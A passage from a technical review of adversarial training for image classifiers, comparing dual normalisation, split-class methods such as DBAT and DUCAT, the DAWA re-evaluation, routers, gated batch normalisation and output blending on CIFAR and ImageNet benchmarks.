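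Separating the normalisation statistics was nearly sufficient on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which still favours a role for statistics. But this could happen even if the two domains are close together, because separate statistics also make the network compute slightly different functions for the two kinds of batch. If 768 numbers can switch a transformer between modes, a small difference in normalisation may be enough to do the same. This would also explain why the effect weakens at 16/255, where the two tasks conflict more and the network needs more freedom to separate them.

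The two-task hypothesis explains more of the evidence but is vaguer, because it does not predict how many parameters need to be separate or where in the network they should be. Duplicating the final classifier worked noticeably less well than duplicating normalisation. The most direct test would be to measure which features each mode uses on the same image.

The practical case for separate parameters is weak for robustness alone. Xie and Yuille's dual network was 0.9 points less robust than the one trained without clean images, and the transformer with two tokens lost more robustness. Separate parameters are useful for training on clean images as well, either to get AdvProp's gains in ordinary accuracy or to have two modes in one network.

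### Separate parameters in recent work

Some recent papers still give the original explanation. *DisCoPatch* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, repeats that batch normalisation has become less effective because clean and adversarial samples have distinct distributions. *SOLAR* (2025) gives the same reason for using dual normalisation. It trains one large network from which users can take smaller ones for different devices, and adds a separate output layer for each of them. Dual normalisation may well work in *SOLAR* even if the stated reason is wrong.

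Other methods add small trainable modules called adapters to an existing network. *Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy of Vision Transformers* (2023) inserts them into every block of a transformer trained on ordinary images, which takes much less computation than adversarially training the whole model. *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also uses an adapter to reduce computation, and does adversarial training on the network's features.

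A model can also share all its parameters between clean and adversarial images but let only clean images update some of them. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) represents each class by a prototype, a point in feature space that its images should lie close to. Clean images update both the feature extractor and the prototypes. Training on adversarial images leaves the prototypes fixed, so perturbations cannot move them away from the clean images of their class. This resembles the one-sided alignment of Waseda and colleagues, where only the adversarial features move.

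At the other extreme, *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) uses two whole branches, one fine-tuned on adversarial images and one trained only on clean images. It combines them according to each branch's confidence.

Separate normalisation is easiest to justify when the domains are clearly different. In *UNIFY*, Tareen and Yuan (2026) trained one ResNet-34 on five datasets, from handwritten digits to colour photographs in 200 classes. Each dataset had its own normalisation layers and final classifier, and all five shared the rest of the network. The combined network was slightly more accurate on average than five separate ones and took up 87 megabytes instead of 428. At test time, a dataset identifier selects which layers to use. Users can supply this identifier because they know whether they are classifying digits or clothes, but they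 do not know whether an image is clean or adversarial.

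## Should each class be split into a clean and an adversarial one?

If a network has separate parameters for its clean and robust modes, someone has to choose the mode for every input. Splitting each class into a clean and an adversarial one avoids this choice. The network then has $2K$ outputs for $K$ original classes, such as "clean cat" and "adversarial cat" for "cat", and a fixed rule merges each pair into one class at test time.

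DBAT and DUCAT both split each class into a clean and an adversarial one. Compared with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, DBAT gains about ten points of clean accuracy and loses about eleven under AutoAttack. DUCAT's reported gains in clean and robust accuracy were large, but its robust accuracy fell by half when other researchers used an attack that accounted for its rule for merging the two classes.

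### How DBAT works

Levi and Kontorovich's double boundary adversarial training (DBAT) starts from the hypothesis that the adversarial examples made from a class follow their own distribution, so a network should learn them as a separate class. Standard adversarial training needs one boundary around both clean and adversarial cat images, which gets complicated where the adversarial cat images lie among clean truck images. Splitting the class lets the network draw two simpler boundaries.

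Each training step works as follows:

1. For every clean image of class $y$, pick a random target from the $2K$ labels, leaving out $y$ and $y+K$.
2. Run ten steps of PGD towards that target, with a budget of 8/255.
3. Give the result the label $y+K$, whatever the target was.
4. Update the network on the clean and adversarial images together, using ordinary cross-entropy over all $2K$ outputs.

At test time, the network returns a probability $v_k$ for each of the $2K$ labels. The merging rule keeps the larger probability in each pair and predicts

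$$\hat y = \arg\max_{k\le K}\;\max(v_k,\,v_{k+K})$$

For example, suppose "clean cat" gets 0.30, "adversarial cat" 0.25, "clean truck" 0.05 and "adversarial truck" 0.40. The answer is "truck", because "adversarial truck" has the highest single score. Adding the two scores for each class would give "cat" instead, with 0.55 against 0.45, but such cases seem to be rare. When Levi and Kontorovich tried adding the scores, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed the same.

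The random targets solve a problem that split classes create. An untargeted attack on a clean cat could settle for "adversarial cat", which counts as a wrong label during the attack but becomes the right answer after merging. Random targets rule this out, and they also make the adversarial cats more varied. The choice of target affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Attack used in training | Clean | AutoAttack |
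|---|---|---|
| Random target | 95.01% | 40.08% |
| Least likely class as target | 95.67% | 34.42% |
| Untargeted | 92.18% | 44.13% |

The method adds little overhead to adversarial training because only the last layer grows. With 100 classes, the extra outputs need about 64,000 weights, or 0.13% of the network, and training takes at most 2% to 3% longer than with TRADES.

### The argument from sample complexity

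Levi and Kontorovich argue that splitting each class in two can make learning easier, because the simpler boundaries can more than make up for the difficulty that doubling the number of classes would normally add. They measure complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way.

Suppose a system has one yes-or-no classifier per class, all from a family with VC dimension $V$, and trains them on $n$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the test error of every classifier exceeds its training error by at most

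$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{V+\log(K/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Now suppose each class is a union of two simpler sets, and that classifiers with VC dimension $V/2$ are enough for those. If the system learns the $2K$ simpler sets separately, the bound becomes

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{V/2+\log(2K/\delta)}{n}}$$

With $V = 1000$, $K = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator falls from 1,005.3 to 506.0, so the bound shrinks by about 29% and the same guarantee requires about half as many examples. Halving $V$ subtracts 500 from the numerator, while doubling the number of classes adds only 0.7 because the numerator depends on the logarithm of that number.

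The argument depends on the classes being unions of simpler sets. Levi and Kontorovich show that this can happen with simple shapes. Half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin in $d$ dimensions have VC dimension $d$, and unions of two of them have VC dimension at least $2d$. Nobody has shown that clean and adversarial cats have this structure inside a deep network. If splitting leaves $V$ unchanged, the bound gets very slightly worse. The argument also relies on the VC dimension, which Levi and Kontorovich acknowledge is a poor guide to large networks. They therefore give a second version based on Rademacher complexity, which takes the data into account, and reach the same conclusion.

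The other condition is that the attacker fixes a way of perturbing images before seeing any data. The perturbed images are then independent draws from a single distribution, as the bound requires. PGD breaks this condition because it attacks the current network. In the example with two Gaussian classes, the four-way split did well against a fixed shift, but its accuracy fell to 0.6% when the attacker could choose the shift.

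The bound applies to each of the 20 classifiers separately, but the merged answer "cat" relies on two of them. In the worst case their errors add up, so the bound for the merged class is 2 × 0.71 = 1.42 times the original one. The 29% reduction in the bound therefore doesn't carry over to the final classifier. This doesn't show that splitting hurts, since a bound only limits how large the error can be. Levi and Kontorovich present the theory as a plausibility argument, and the evidence for DBAT has to come from the experiments.

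### Almost no loss of clean accuracy

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for a WideResNet-34-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Generalist, a competing method that uses ordinary labels, trains one network for clean accuracy and another for robustness, and regularly combines their weights.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 85.10% | 54.46% | 51.52% |
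| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.56% | 53.08% |
| Generalist | 91.03% | 56.92% | 52.91% |
| DBAT | 95.01% | 54.61% | 40.08% |

DBAT's accuracy is within half a point of the ordinary network's on clean images and matches that of standard adversarial training under PGD, but it is 11.4 points lower than adversarial training's under AutoAttack. DBAT loses 14.5 points from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with 2.9 for adversarial training.

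Levi and Kontorovich attribute this drop to the adversarial classes, which the network learned from PGD images. If they are right, the DBAT network has partly learned to recognise the perturbations of one attack. A two-dimensional plot of the network's outputs fits this explanation. Clean and adversarial test images hardly mix in it, and most of the confusion is between classes of the same kind, such as adversarial cats and adversarial dogs. The network therefore learns to tell clean images from adversarial ones, at least for PGD, but an attacker can use perturbations that look different.

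The weight λ on the adversarial images in the loss controls the trade-off:

| λ | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.81% | 18.40% |
| 0.5 | 95.70% | 34.56% |
| 1 (default) | 95.01% | 40.08% |
| 2 | 93.52% | 42.97% |
| 4 | 93.24% | 44.47% |
| 8 | 92.56% | 45.91% |

Raising the weight can't make DBAT as robust as standard adversarial training. At a weight of 8, DBAT is still 5.6 points less robust, and training starts to diverge at weights above 10. A weight of 0.1, however, gives higher clean accuracy than ordinary training. AdvProp also improved clean accuracy on ImageNet by training on adversarial images.

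The gain in clean accuracy is larger on CIFAR-100, and on SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, DBAT matches the ordinary network:

| Dataset and method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.30% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, standard adversarial training | 56.73% | 28.45% | 24.12% |
| CIFAR-100, DBAT | 75.18% | 27.22% | 18.17% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 96.85% | 0% | 0% |
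| SVHN, standard adversarial training | 89.90% | 49.45% | 45.25% |
| SVHN, DBAT | 96.86% | 49.31% | 40.49% |

On CIFAR-100, DBAT gains 18.5 points of clean accuracy and loses 6 points of robust accuracy, a much better trade-off than on CIFAR-10. Levi and Kontorovich suspect that the small number of images per class makes the new adversarial classes hard to learn.

DBAT also beat the other robust methods on all 18 kinds of image corruption. Its average lead over the next-best method was 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 points on CIFAR-100. Its higher accuracy on clean images probably explains much of this lead, as it did for DIAL.

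### What the attacker knows about the merging rule

An attacker who has the weights of a split-class network may or may not take the merging rule into account. Levi and Kontorovich ran AutoAttack with three levels of knowledge:

| Attacker's knowledge | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, ignores merging | 50.31% | 23.16% | 56.60% |
| Weights, has to guess the merging rule | 47.82% | 20.87% | 48.58% |
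| Weights and the exact merging rule | 40.08% | 18.17% | 40.49% |

They use the last row for their main results, although they consider that attacker unrealistically strong. A defender could publish the weights but keep the merging rule secret, or change it at any time.

That would be weak protection, because there are few sensible ways to merge two numbers and some are equivalent. Levi and Kontorovich tested the sum and the mean of each pair as alternatives to the maximum, but the mean is half the sum, so the two give the same prediction for every image. An attacker could try each plausible rule and keep whatever works. The last row is therefore the right one to compare with other defences, and it shows that ignoring the merging rule overstates robustness on CIFAR-10 by ten points.

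Levi and Kontorovich also tried attacks that skip the merging rule and target the network's features or scores directly. DBAT kept 84.5% to 86.8% accuracy under these attacks, but AutoAttack had already reduced the same network to 40.08% within the same budget. Levi and Kontorovich take the higher accuracy as a sign of strength, but it only shows that the other attacks were weak.

### DUCAT and the examples that always fail

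Wang and colleagues suspect that source labels give the network two incompatible goals. They proposed a softer version of splitting called dummy classes-based adversarial training (DUCAT). A dummy class is the adversarial partner of an ordinary class.

Wang and colleagues draw their evidence against source labels from four networks, each trained with a different robust method on CIFAR-10. For more than 80% of test images, a ten-step PGD attack fooled either all four networks or none of them. Up to 40% of the adversarial examples always succeeded. Examples that fooled one network also fooled the other three much more often than examples that had failed against the first. They conclude that the fault lies in the methods' shared requirement that an altered cat be classified as a cat.

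The overlap is real, but it has simpler explanations. The four networks have the same architecture and training images, so the same images should be difficult for all of them. Their clean accuracy is only 78% to 83%, so the 40% presumably includes many images that they misclassify without any attack. "Always" is also too strong, because the best CIFAR-10 models train with source labels too, and they classify about 75% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. With larger networks and more data, many of the supposedly impossible examples can be classified correctly.

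Wang and Liu, who had both worked on DUCAT, later offered a different diagnosis in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025). They measured how far an attack moves a network's class scores and found that, in an adversarially trained network, the scores moved less for the examples that fooled it than for those it resisted. The failures therefore seem to come from images that lie too close to a decision boundary, and the network has already learned to treat the clean and altered versions alike. To address this, they keep the $K$ ordinary outputs and the source labels, and train the scores to change evenly along the path from the clean image to the adversarial one.

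### Two-hot labels

Wang and colleagues first tried separating the two completely, labelling clean images $y$ and adversarial ones $y+K$. Accuracy was very high on clean images and under the ten-step PGD attack used in training, but it collapsed under AutoAttack. They concluded that the network had memorised the training attack.

DBAT uses the same hard labels and does not collapse, so hard labels alone cannot explain the collapse. The two experiments differed in network, training schedule and training attack, and no one has tested which difference matters. But both networks do much worse under AutoAttack than under PGD.

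DUCAT's answer is a two-hot label, which divides the probability between the two members of a pair. A clean cat is mostly "clean cat" and partly "adversarial cat". If the network cannot manage the preferred label, the partner is the next-best answer. Write $p_k$ for the probability of label $k$. The loss for an image $x$ and its adversarial copy $x'$ is

$$-\alpha\big[\beta_1\log p_y(x)+(1-\beta_1)\log p_{y+K}(x)\big]-(1-\alpha)\big[\beta_2\log p_{y+K}(x')+(1-\beta_2)\log p_y(x')\big]$$

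Here α sets the weight of clean images, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much probability goes to the preferred label. Wang and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta_1 = 0.75$ and $\beta_2 = 1$. With these values, only the clean images have soft labels, since the label for an adversarial cat puts all its probability on "adversarial cat".

DUCAT also introduces its new loss late in training. On CIFAR-10, it trains the network for 105 rounds with ordinary adversarial training and uses the new loss only for the last 25. Starting five rounds earlier led to serious overfitting, with a gap of up to 20 points between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack. This suggests that soft labels did not remove the problem seen in the hard-label version.

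DUCAT's reported results were still strong. It can be added to other robust training methods, including MART, which treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones, and consistency training, which encourages similar outputs on attacked versions of the same image. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Base method | Clean, alone | Clean, with DUCAT | AutoAttack, alone | AutoAttack, with DUCAT |
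|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.92% | 88.81% | 46.74% | 58.61% |
| Consistency training | 83.42% | 89.51% | 47.72% | 57.18% |
| MART | 77.93% | 80.65% | 46.70% | 50.18% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 77.74% | 47.62% | 48.17% |

The ResNet-18's 58.61% should have raised suspicion, because it is slightly higher than the 58.09% of the best RobustBench entry without extra data, which uses a much larger network, a WideResNet-34-20.

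### Why AutoAttack gave the wrong answer

AutoAttack normally looks for an image on which some other output beats the true class. With $z_k$ for the score of label $k$, it aims for

$$z_y < \max_{i\ne y} z_i$$

For a network with merged pairs, this isn't enough. The final answer changes only if a label from a different pair beats both members of the true one:

$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K}) < \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i$$

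Suppose an attack on a cat image produces scores of 2 for "clean cat", 3 for "adversarial cat" and 1 for "clean truck", with every other class lower. This meets the usual condition for a successful attack, because 3 is greater than 2. But the merging rule turns "adversarial cat" back into "cat", so the defender counts the prediction as correct. Training has made the partner class the easiest one for the attack to reach, so most attempts end there. None-of-the-above classes cause the same problem for standard attacks.

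Wang and colleagues consider whether an attacker could get around the dummy classes. They assume that the attacker has all the weights and can see that there are $2K$ outputs, but does not know which outputs are paired, since a defender could shuffle their order. But the pairs would be easy to discover. The training label for a clean cat image puts a quarter of the probability on the paired dummy class, so an attacker could run a few photographs of cats through the network and see which other output also gets a high probability.

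Wang and colleagues also tested a ten-step PGD attack aimed at a random wrong class. DUCAT kept 70.23% accuracy when the target was an ordinary class and 70.77% when it was a dummy class. Both figures are higher than the 65.10% under untargeted PGD, which led them to conclude that targeted attacks are less dangerous. But a single random target is a weak test for any network, because the target class may be far away. Standard adversarial training without DUCAT scored 73.02% on the same test, so DUCAT made the network less robust to this targeted attack. It also lowered the accuracy of consistency training from 74.26% to 72.41%. Wang and colleagues had reported DUCAT's largest gains for these two training methods.

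### The re-evaluation

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack around the correct condition. At every step, it raises a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for the true class and one for its partner:

$$a\,L(z,\,y)+(1-a)\,L(z,\,y+K),\qquad a=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y-z_{y+K})}}$$

The weight $a$ makes the attack focus on whichever of the two labels currently has the higher score. In the example with scores of 2 and 3, and with $c = 2$, about 88% of the weight goes on "adversarial cat". The rest goes on "clean cat", so that it does not become the top label instead. A very large $c$ would make the attack switch abruptly between the two labels, and this worked less well. Before computing the losses, the attack divides all scores by the gap between the two highest ones, which limits rounding errors in the gradient.

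The basic version takes 100 steps. A longer version takes 1,000 and also aims at specific wrong classes. Yu and colleagues ran both on six DUCAT models with a budget of 8/255:

| Dataset and base method | AutoAttack, without DUCAT | AutoAttack, with DUCAT | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
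| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 25.02% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency | 25.39% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |

In all six cases, the base method is less robust with DUCAT than without it. The largest reported gain, 11.9 points for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, becomes a loss of 17.2 points. A chart in the same paper shows 26.42% instead of 29.52% for that model, but the conclusion is the same with either figure.

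The attack needed little computation. Against the first model, it beat AutoAttack's result within three steps, whereas AutoAttack uses 4,900. AutoAttack did worse because it optimized the wrong objective, not because it used too little computation.

The re-evaluation also undermines DUCAT's other reported strengths, such as its resistance to larger perturbations, because Wang and colleagues measured them with attacks that ignore the merging rule.

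They do not seem to have published a reply. *Robust Alignment*, which five of DUCAT's six creators published about a month after the re-evaluation, leaves DUCAT out of its main comparisons. It returns to ordinary labels and reports that images near a decision boundary need much smaller perturbations in training. Cutting the perturbation budget for these images to a tenth improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the full method reaches 83.69% clean and 47.94% robust accuracy, about one point more on each than standard adversarial training. Gains of this size are typical of the field and much smaller than the 6 and 12 points DUCAT reported.

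### Does the same problem affect DBAT?

Yu and colleagues tested only DUCAT models, and there appears to be no independent attack on DBAT. But Levi and Kontorovich had already avoided the main error. Their strongest attacker runs AutoAttack on the merged output, so it has to beat both the clean and adversarial cat classes, and reaching "adversarial cat" doesn't count as success. Their 40.08% therefore measures the same thing as the 29.52% for DUCAT.

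The reported robust accuracy could still be too high. When the merging rule is the maximum, the attack lowers only the label that currently scores higher, so it can switch abruptly between labels, and this kind of switch made DAWA weaker. Levi and Kontorovich tested a smooth substitute for the maximum and several random restarts, and the results on CIFAR-10 changed by only about 0.2 points. On SVHN, robust accuracy was 36.00% when they merged by adding and 40.49% with the maximum, so the merging rule can matter on that dataset. Running DAWA on DBAT would be an easy way to check the figures.

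### Splitting compared with training for less robustness

Training against a weaker attack is a simple way to trade some robustness for clean accuracy. Splitting each class into a clean and an adversarial one is useful only if it gives a better trade-off.

DUCAT fails this test. Wang and colleagues compared it with other ResNet-18 methods on CIFAR-10, including FAT and DAAT, which adapt the size of the training perturbation to each image. FAT and DAAT have clean accuracies of 87.97% and 88.31%, compared with 88.81% for DUCAT. They score 43.90% and 44.32% under AutoAttack, whereas DUCAT scores 29.52% under the attack designed for it. DUCAT's clean accuracy is therefore less than one point higher than theirs, while its robustness is more than 14 points lower.

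The case for DBAT is better. Levi and Kontorovich varied the trade-off weight in TRADES and found that TRADES could not match DBAT's clean accuracy without losing nearly all of its robustness. They also ran standard adversarial training with DBAT's random targets, which weaken the training attack. The table shows this result alongside others for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The weight-averaging row comes from Wang and Liu, and the DIAL row comes from the DIAL paper.

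| Method | Outputs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 10 | 85.10% | 51.52% |
| The same, with weight averaging | 10 | 87.66% | 52.65% |
| The same, with random targets | 10 | about 88% | 45.94% |
| DIAL, cross-entropy version | 10 | 89.59% | 49.85% |
| Generalist | 10 | 91.03% | 52.91% |
| DBAT, weight 8 | 20 | 92.56% | 45.91% |
| DBAT, weight 1 | 20 | 95.01% | 40.08% |

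Standard training with only random targets added is as robust as DBAT at a weight of 8, but DBAT has about 4.5 points more clean accuracy. Part of this lead comes from two additions unrelated to splitting: DBAT averages the network's weights over training and blanks out small patches of the training images. Without these additions, DBAT at its default weight loses 2.2 points of clean accuracy and 3.6 points of robust accuracy. If they help as much at a weight of 8, and the random-target network did not have them, splitting would gain 2.3 points of clean accuracy and lose 3.6 points of robust accuracy, which is an ordinary trade-off.

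Generalist has only ten outputs and is 7 points more robust than DBAT at a weight of 8, with 1.5 points less clean accuracy. So splitting is a poor choice for someone who can accept 91% clean accuracy. DBAT's advantage is at higher clean accuracy. It reaches 95% while keeping 40% robust accuracy, and no other method in the table gets close to that clean accuracy.

The experiments do not show that the new *labels* are responsible, because doubling the outputs also gives the network a second final classifier. Zhang and colleagues had already found that a second final classifier can fix hybrid training even when clean and adversarial images both keep their source labels. A fair test would train Zhang's network with DBAT's random targets, weight averaging and image patches, then compare it with DBAT under the same attack.

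Whether DBAT's trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $p$ of inputs is attacked, overall accuracy is $(1-p)$ times the clean accuracy plus $p$ times the robust accuracy. By this measure, DBAT at its default weight beats the ordinary network when $p$ is above about 1%, and it beats Generalist when $p$ is below about 24%. On CIFAR-100, it beats standard adversarial training when $p$ is below about 75%. But this calculation treats every error as equally serious, and an attacker who finds an image that fools the network can send it repeatedly.

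## What happens at test time, when nobody supplies the label?

A network with separate clean and robust branches can give two different answers for the same image. During training, the domain label determines which branch to use, but test images have no domain label.

In the dual normalisation network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy depends heavily on which branch is used at test time. The clean branch has 94.91% accuracy on clean images and 0.10% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, while the robust branch has 82.77% and 46.19%.

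The simplest option is to always use the same branch. AdvProp keeps only the clean branch because its users want clean accuracy. Someone who wants both clean and adversarial accuracy needs either a router that picks a branch for each image or a blend of the two branches' outputs.

### What a router gains and loses

Suppose the router sends a share $c$ of clean images to the clean branch and a share $a$ of attacked images to the robust branch. If its errors are independent of the branches' errors, then

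$$\text{clean} = 94.91\,c + 82.77\,(1-c), \qquad \text{robust} = 46.19\,a + 0.10\,(1-a)$$

A router that picks the right branch for 90% of clean images and 90% of attacked ones gives about 93.7% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy. That is 1.2 points below the better branch on clean images and 4.6 points below the better branch on attacked ones.

Sending 1% of clean images to the robust branch lowers clean accuracy by only 0.12 points, because that branch still classifies most of them correctly. Sending 1% of attacked images to the other branch lowers accuracy on attacked images by 0.46 points. The router should therefore be biased towards the robust branch. If it routes 80% of clean images and 98% of attacked ones correctly, the network's accuracy is 92.5% on clean images and 45.3% on attacked ones.

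This also means a router can tolerate many more false alarms than a system that stops a car. Carlini and Wagner measured 81% detection and 28% false alarms for one early detector, which makes it useless as an alarm. Used as a router here, a detector with those rates would give 91.5% clean and 37.4% robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy depends somewhat on whether routing errors are independent of the robust branch's errors. If the robust branch would have correctly classified all of the 10% of attacked images sent to the wrong branch, robust accuracy would be about 36% instead of 41.6%.

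An attacker matters far more, since one who always fools the router reduces robust accuracy to 0.10%. This requires a perturbation that the router classifies as clean and that also fools the clean branch. Fooling the clean branch is easy because ordinary networks often fail after changes much smaller than 8/255, which leaves most of the perturbation budget for fooling the router. A small perturbation may even get past the router with no extra effort, as it did with Gong and colleagues' detector.

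### A switch that looks almost perfect

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, built a router as a by-product of robust training. Their network splits an image's features into three parts. The robust features should stay the same under attack, the non-robust features should predict the class only on clean images, and the domain-specific features should show whether the image is clean or adversarial. A discriminator learns to predict the domain label from the domain-specific features, while the robust and non-robust features are trained to make that label hard to predict from them.

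At test time, the discriminator sends images it classifies as clean to an ordinary network and the rest to the robust one. On CIFAR-10, it detected 99.86% of attacked images and never flagged a clean one. Clean accuracy rose from 83.52% to 96.20%, the same as the ordinary network's, while accuracy under PGD fell only from 57.97% to 57.88%. This small drop is consistent with the calculation above, since 99.86% of 57.97% is 57.89%.

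However, the paper reports no attack that targets the discriminator, and Tramèr's theorem gives a strong reason to expect such an attack to succeed. The false alarms, missed attacks and clean error add up to about 4%, so if the detection rates held for every attack, the ordinary network and the discriminator together would have 96% robust accuracy with rejection. Assuming the usual test budget of 8/255, the theorem would then imply a classifier with 96% robust accuracy at 4/255. The leading robust network on CIFAR-10 does not reach 96% even on clean images. The discriminator has probably learned to recognise the perturbations that PGD makes against the robust network. An attacker would instead target the ordinary network and add a term to the attack's loss that pushes the discriminator to output "clean".

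DDAD, the 2025 batch detector, is also a router, because it sends only the batches it flags through its denoiser. It was tested with adaptive attacks, but a router of this kind has to wait for a batch before it can route any input.

### Gated batch normalisation

In *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020) propose more than the two domains discussed so far. According to their multi-domain hypothesis, each type of perturbation comes from its own domain. They consider clean images and attacks under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits. The ℓ1 limit caps the total size of the changes, so it allows large changes to a few pixels. Training against one type of attack often gives little protection against the others.

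Each normalisation layer in their network has four branches and a small gate, which is a classifier that looks at the layer's input and outputs a probability $g_k$ for each domain. The layer's output is the weighted sum

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3} g_k\,\mathrm{BN}_k(x)$$

During training, PGD makes three adversarial copies of every clean batch. The domain labels determine which branch each copy passes through, and the gates learn to predict those labels. At test time, the gates' predictions replace the labels, and the model uses them to weight and sum the branches' outputs. Using only the most likely branch gives nearly the same accuracy.

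The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. For a linear classifier, Liu and colleagues prove that the three attacks shift a class by different amounts in different directions, so the resulting distributions are a positive distance apart. Such distributions can still overlap heavily, as in the example with two Gaussian classes. Liu and colleagues also plot the branches' running statistics, which differ between domains, but this plot has the same flaw as Xie and Yuille's because each kind of image passed through its own branch. In the first layer, before the images pass through any separate branch, the statistics almost coincide. The gates nevertheless predict the domain best in that layer, so the images do differ, but in ways that barely affect the mean and variance.

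The table shows accuracy for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budgets are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.03 for ℓ∞. An image counts as correct in the "all" column only if every attack fails on it.

| Training method | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | All | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks only | 17.9% | 50.3% | 42.1% | 17.8% | 84.2% |
| All three types together | 44.9% | 59.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% | 80.6% |
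| Worst type at each attack step | 43.7% | 58.9% | 38.0% | 37.9% | 79.1% |
| Two branches (clean, adversarial) and a gate | 44.9% | 20.8% | 40.1% | 20.7% | 79.4% |
| Four branches and gates | 57.7% | 68.9% | 49.9% | 48.7% | 80.7% |

The detailed results cast doubt on the reported 11-point lead over the next-best method. A single-step attack lowered the gated network's accuracy to 56.0%, while 1,000 steps of PGD with the same budget lowered it only to 58.1%. The longer attack should do more damage, and the same reversal occurs in two other architectures. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was also slightly more effective than AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD. Both patterns suggest that the gates spoil the gradients PGD needs. Some of the reported figures also cannot be right. The two-branch network's reported accuracy is 14.5% under Square Attack alone but 40.8% under AutoAttack,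 which includes Square Attack.

Liu and colleagues tried attacks aimed at the gates. In one test, they perturbed adversarial images again until the gates misclassified their domain. On ℓ1 images, the first gate's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 48.2%, but the network still classified 71% to 73% of the images correctly. That is higher than its accuracy under ordinary PGD, so the attack was weaker, because it was designed only to mislead the gates and not to make the network choose the wrong class. In a second test, they attacked the network through one chosen branch at a time, which gave about the same accuracy as ordinary PGD. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on detectors raised the classification loss and misled the detector at the same time, but neither of these tests did both.

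The gates make many mistakes even when they are not under attack. They recognise clean images 79.7% of the time in the first layer and 62.7% in the last. Clean accuracy is 9 points below that of an ordinary network, so the clean branch does not recover the accuracy lost to robust training. The gates also have no branch for a type of perturbation that was missing from training. When Liu and colleagues left out ℓ2 attacks, accuracy under ℓ2 PGD fell from 69.5% to 41.8%. An ungated network trained on all three types reached 59.2%.

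### A specialist for each type of perturbation

Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, use whole networks instead of branches. Their system, PROTECTOR, first classifies the perturbation type, then passes the image to a network trained against that type. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report over 5% better accuracy than earlier adversarial training under the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. They also report large gains when the attacks include spatial distortions and colour changes.

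Maini and colleagues argue that the attacker faces a trade-off. An ℓ∞ perturbation, for example, changes every pixel slightly. If the router classifies it as ℓ∞, the input goes to the ℓ∞ specialist, which has trained to resist such perturbations. To reach the ℓ1 specialist instead, the perturbation has to look like a few large changes, which that specialist has trained to resist. The more the attacker alters the perturbation to fool the router, the less freedom remains to fool the specialist. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple artificial task.

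The argument holds only if every specialist is robust to some attack, so it does not carry over to a pair of clean and robust branches. An adversarial image that looks clean goes to the clean branch, which has almost no robustness. The attacker then only has to balance looking clean against fooling an ordinary network, and a very small perturbation can fool an ordinary network.

*Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (2021) also combines several networks to defend against multiple perturbation types, and reports better results than earlier adversarial training on the union of those types.

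### Blending the outputs

Blending uses both branches on every image. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, the paper that introduced NoFrost, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) blended the class scores of a dual normalisation network on ImageNet, using a ResNet-26 and a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice the standard one. With all the weight on the clean branch, the network had 69.71% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under a version of PGD. With 90% of the weight on the robust branch, those figures were 57.08% and 6.27%. Blending inside the network, after each normalisation layer, gave a worse trade-off than blending the final scores.

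Raw scores have a weakness, because they can be arbitrarily large. An attacked clean branch can then outvote the robust one even with a small weight. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, therefore mix probabilities, using two separately trained networks. With $p_k$ for the standard network's probability of class $k$ and $q_k$ for the robust network's, the mixed score is

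$$\log\big((1-\alpha)\,p_k(x) + \alpha\,q_k(x)\big)$$

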